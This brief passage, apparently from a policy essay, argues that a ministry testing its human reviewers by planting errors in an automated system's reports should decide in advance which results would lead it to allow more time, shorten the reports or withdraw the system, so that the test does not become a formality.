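A test can also become a formality. If the leads caught only 70 of the 200 planted errors and the ministry carried on as before, officials could still tell critics that they had tested the human check. Before the test, the ministry should decide what results would lead it to allow more time, shorten the reports or withdraw the system.
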